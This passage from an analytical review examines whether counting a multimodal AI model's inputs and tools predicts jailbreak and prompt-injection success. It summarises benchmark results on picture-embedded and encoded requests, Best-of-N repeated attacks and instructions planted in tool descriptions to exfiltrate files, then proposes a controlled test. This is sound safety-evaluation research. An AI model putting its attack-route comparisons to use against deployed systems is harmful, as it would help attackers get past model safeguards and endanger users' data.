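| Its success rate for one medium | Straight line fitted to the other ten | 9.8 points | 0.20 |
| Its success rate for two media | That rate plus the average rise in the other ten | 3.7 points | 0.70 |

The two-media rate predicts the three-media rate well partly because both come from the same requests and judges. Measuring it also takes much of the work of the full test. The one-medium rate predicts only slightly better than the average does, and with 11 models that could be luck. Its prediction is far off for MiniCPM-o 2.6, which had nearly the same one-medium rate as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (17.6% against 18.4%) but a much higher three-media rate (60.2% against 33.5%).

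Changing the weights wouldn't make the count predict attack success. Any weight that depends only on the kind of input is the same for all 11 models, and a weight that varies by model would have to come from attack results. But Howard and his co-authors had already warned against using such scores to compare systems that aren't closely related, and models from different developers usually aren't. These results are a good reason not to rank models by their inputs, but a count might still work for comparing configurations of one model.

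The same data offer some evidence that using more media raises attack success, but the size of the increase varies widely by model. All 11 models had a higher success rate with three media than with one, but the rise was 4.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.5 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so a fixed weight per medium can't fit both. Pan and colleagues changed only the form of each request. They didn't test the effect of switching off one of the model's inputs, which a developer deciding whether to offer audio uploads would want to know.

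Their consistency score hints at what such a switch might do. It is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's safety scores across the 24 forms of request, so a model that is equally safe in every form scores 1. Unified-IO 2 scored 0.83, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.82 and VITA-1.5 0.42. Blocking one medium could therefore matter a lot for VITA-1.5 but would probably matter little for the other two, even though one of them is the most vulnerable of the 11 models to three-media requests and the other is the least.

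Tools are a harder case for counting because adding one may raise or lower attack success. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to handle a picture, including answering directly and calling an external image tool. Calling the tool gave the lowest jailbreak rates, although a count would rate that design as more exposed than answering directly. In contrast, Takehi and colleagues found in a matched comparison that image tools made all 11 models refuse less often. The two studies used different requests and set-ups, so both results could be right. If they are, any measure that gives an image tool a fixed positive weight would be wrong.

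### Model, attack method and prompt style

If entry points explain so little of the difference between models, other features of the test must explain more. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effects of these features in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a separate benchmark despite the similar name. They ran eight image-and-text jailbreak methods on 16 models, with prompts phrased as statements, requests for advice or commands. They counted a reply as a success only if it scored at least 3 each for harmfulness (out of 10), how well it answered the prompt (out of 5) and detail (out of 5).

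They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success as

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + style effect + attack effect + model effect

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds. A positive coefficient means that a feature makes success more likely. To take a made-up value, a coefficient of 0.7 would roughly double the odds. Jia and colleagues chart the coefficients as an account of what makes models vulnerable in their own data, and they don't use them to forecast results for new models. The number of entry points isn't among the variables, and it could hardly have been, since every attack used text and a picture.

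Their conclusion about style is unclear. They write in the appendix text that commands consistently had the highest success rate, but write in the chart caption that requests for advice did.

The success rates they publish for each model and attack give a better idea of the relative sizes. Across ten of the models and six of the attacks, differences between the models' averages account for 48.8% of the variance, and differences between the attacks' averages for only 5.6%. The other 45.6% comes from how particular models respond to particular attacks. Most of the percentages fit samples of 1,500 replies, so chance can explain little of this. Two of the attacks show how large the differences are:

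| Model | Request printed in a picture | Request disguised by an encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 51.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5% | 0.3% |

Knowing only which model was attacked explains about half of the variation, so a surface score has a strong baseline to beat. DeepSeek-VL2 looks like the safest model in the table or one of the weakest, depending on the attack. Its replies to the disguised requests scored an average of only 1.19 out of 5 for answering the request, which suggests it failed to identify what the attacker was asking for. A more capable version that accepts the same inputs might be much less safe.

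A model's name is even less informative when filters are added, because they can change an attack's success rate while the model's entry points stay the same. The disguised requests succeeded 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o without a defence, 56.3% with a filter called LlavaGuard and 0.1% with one called QGuard. Against another attack, which distracts the model with extra pictures, QGuard lowered the rate only from 23.0% to 18.7%.

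### Forecasting from a smaller attack

A tester can also forecast a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N in 2024 as a simple attack that makes random superficial changes to a request and tries again until a reply passes the judge or the tries run out. They found that the success rate rises with the number of tries, *N*, in a fairly regular way:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

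Here *a* sets the starting level (a lower *a* means a more vulnerable model), and *b* sets how quickly success rises with more tries. Text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. These two results give *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. With those values, the curve gives 75% after 6,000 tries, and Hughes and colleagues report 74%.

To test the formula as a forecast, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The Claude curve implies a rate of about 62% after 1,000 tries, so a forecast of no further rise would have been about 16 points too low at 10,000. The formula's forecasts tended to be too low for the models that ended with the highest rates. They may also look more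 accurate than forecasts made without any later data, because the researchers simulated shorter runs by resampling recorded tries, and their description suggests that these tries came from the full run.

This is much better evidence of prediction than any surface score has, but the forecast covers only more tries of the same attack, on the same requests and model, through the same input. The rates for different inputs show why that matters:

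| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The larger text budget explains little of the gap, since text attacks on GPT-4o had already reached 87% success after 7,200 tries. Image attacks were consistently less successful than text attacks on the same model, while audio attacks were the most successful kind on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer with only the text curve couldn't have predicted whether image or audio attacks would succeed more or less often than text attacks.

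Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied widely. Curves with the same *b* never cross, so a small test is enough to rank them at every budget. That won't hold for every kind of attack, since the two methods He and colleagues compared switched rank as the budget grew.

The formula may also fit prompt injection. CAISI's results for repeated attempts imply a *b* of about 0.29, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 imply about 0.37. But a curve with two unknowns can pass through any two such points, so these results don't confirm the formula.

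Later work has questioned what the curve measures. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested Best-of-N and three attacks in which a language model writes the prompts, and varied the strictness of the repeat check that each prompt had to pass. Success rates can drop sharply as the strictness setting rises from 1 to 10, because some prompts passed the easier check only by luck.

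How far success rates drop when a prompt must work repeatedly depends on how the 20% average repeat rate is spread across prompts. If every successful prompt had a 20% chance of working again, only 0.8% would work three more times in a row. If a fifth of them always worked again and the rest never did, 20% would work all three times. The Best-of-N curve is the right forecast for an attacker who wants one harmful answer, because that attacker needs only one success. It overstates the danger from an attacker who wants a dependable prompt to share with others.

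### A test that could settle the matter

A better test would switch one model's inputs and tools on and off in every combination, with text input always on. Five switches, for image uploads, audio uploads, a web reader, access to private files and a tool that sends messages, would give 2^5 = 32 configurations. Because the model's weights never change, any difference in attack success would come from what is switched on. The test wouldn't show whether learning to accept images had itself made the model easier to attack.

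Testers should report jailbreak and injection results separately, because they can attempt jailbreaks in all 32 configurations but injections only in the 16 with the web reader. An attacker can steal private files through a web page only in the four configurations that have the reader, the files and the sending tool. The reader should use stored copies of pages, since an ordinary web request can also send data out.

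Every configuration should get the same total budget, such as 100 calls to the model per request, and the attacker should decide how to divide it among the inputs. If each input came with its own 100 tries, larger configurations would look more vulnerable because of the extra attempts. Attackers also need to adapt to each configuration. Zhou and colleagues tuned an attack for three tools, and it never worked with 20 tools until they retuned it. Attackers should also be free to combine entry points. When Zhang and colleagues tested tool-using agents, planting instructions in both a tool's description and a reply posing as the user worked more often, on average, than using either one alone.

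Since a blank picture or a visible tool can change how often a model refuses, the test should include both as controls, and keep the system prompt as constant as it can. Testers should record the result of every try on every request, along with the entry point used and whether the model understood the input. For injections, they should also record whether the agent finished its legitimate task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports

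conditional success rate = successful attacks in completed tasks ÷ completed tasks

This prevents an agent from looking safe only because it can't do anything. But it leaves out attacks that succeed by disrupting the task, so the test should also report the overall rate.

The jailbreak part would need several hundred requests. Suppose switching on images changes the outcome for 15% of requests and raises the attack success rate by a net 5 percentage points. With 400 requests, the margin of error on that rise would be just under 4 points. At 100 calls per request, testing all 32 configurations would take up to 1.28 million calls, which is a lot for human attackers but feasible for automated ones.

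Before the test, supporters of each view would write down their forecasts for every configuration. For jailbreaks, the results out of 100 requests might look like one of these invented patterns:

| Inputs switched on | Separate weaknesses | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 | 20 |
| Text and images | 30 | 21 |
| Text and audio | 28 | 21 |
| Text, images and audio | 38 | 22 |

The first pattern would favour counting entry points, since images add ten successes and audio adds eight whether or not the other input is enabled. The weights would also have to predict the rises in other models, without adjustment, better than those models' text-only rates do. A rise alone wouldn't be enough, because the other views also allow that a new input sometimes helps an attacker.

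The second pattern would favour the view that the model's behaviour determines the risk. In this pattern, the text-only success rate is within two points of every other rate, and nearly all the requests that succeed through images or audio would also succeed through text. Supporters of this view would also expect success rates to differ more between models than between configurations of one model, and safety training to lower the rates even with every input enabled.

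People who measure what an attacker can reach would predict no theft of private files in the 12 web-reading configurations that lack the files or the sending tool, and a jump in the other four. They would almost certainly be right, but this would be weak evidence for their approach, because an agent with no way to send data can't leak it however badly it behaves. It would be more informative to give the agent two or four sending tools instead of one. More frequent thefts would support counting paths, while no increase would support only the simpler rule against having all three capabilities at once. Testers could also repeat the four dangerous configurations on several models. If adaptive attackers usually succeeded against every model, developers would be right to assume that any model can be misled. If some models resisted, their behaviour would deserve more weight than people who measure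 only reach now give it.
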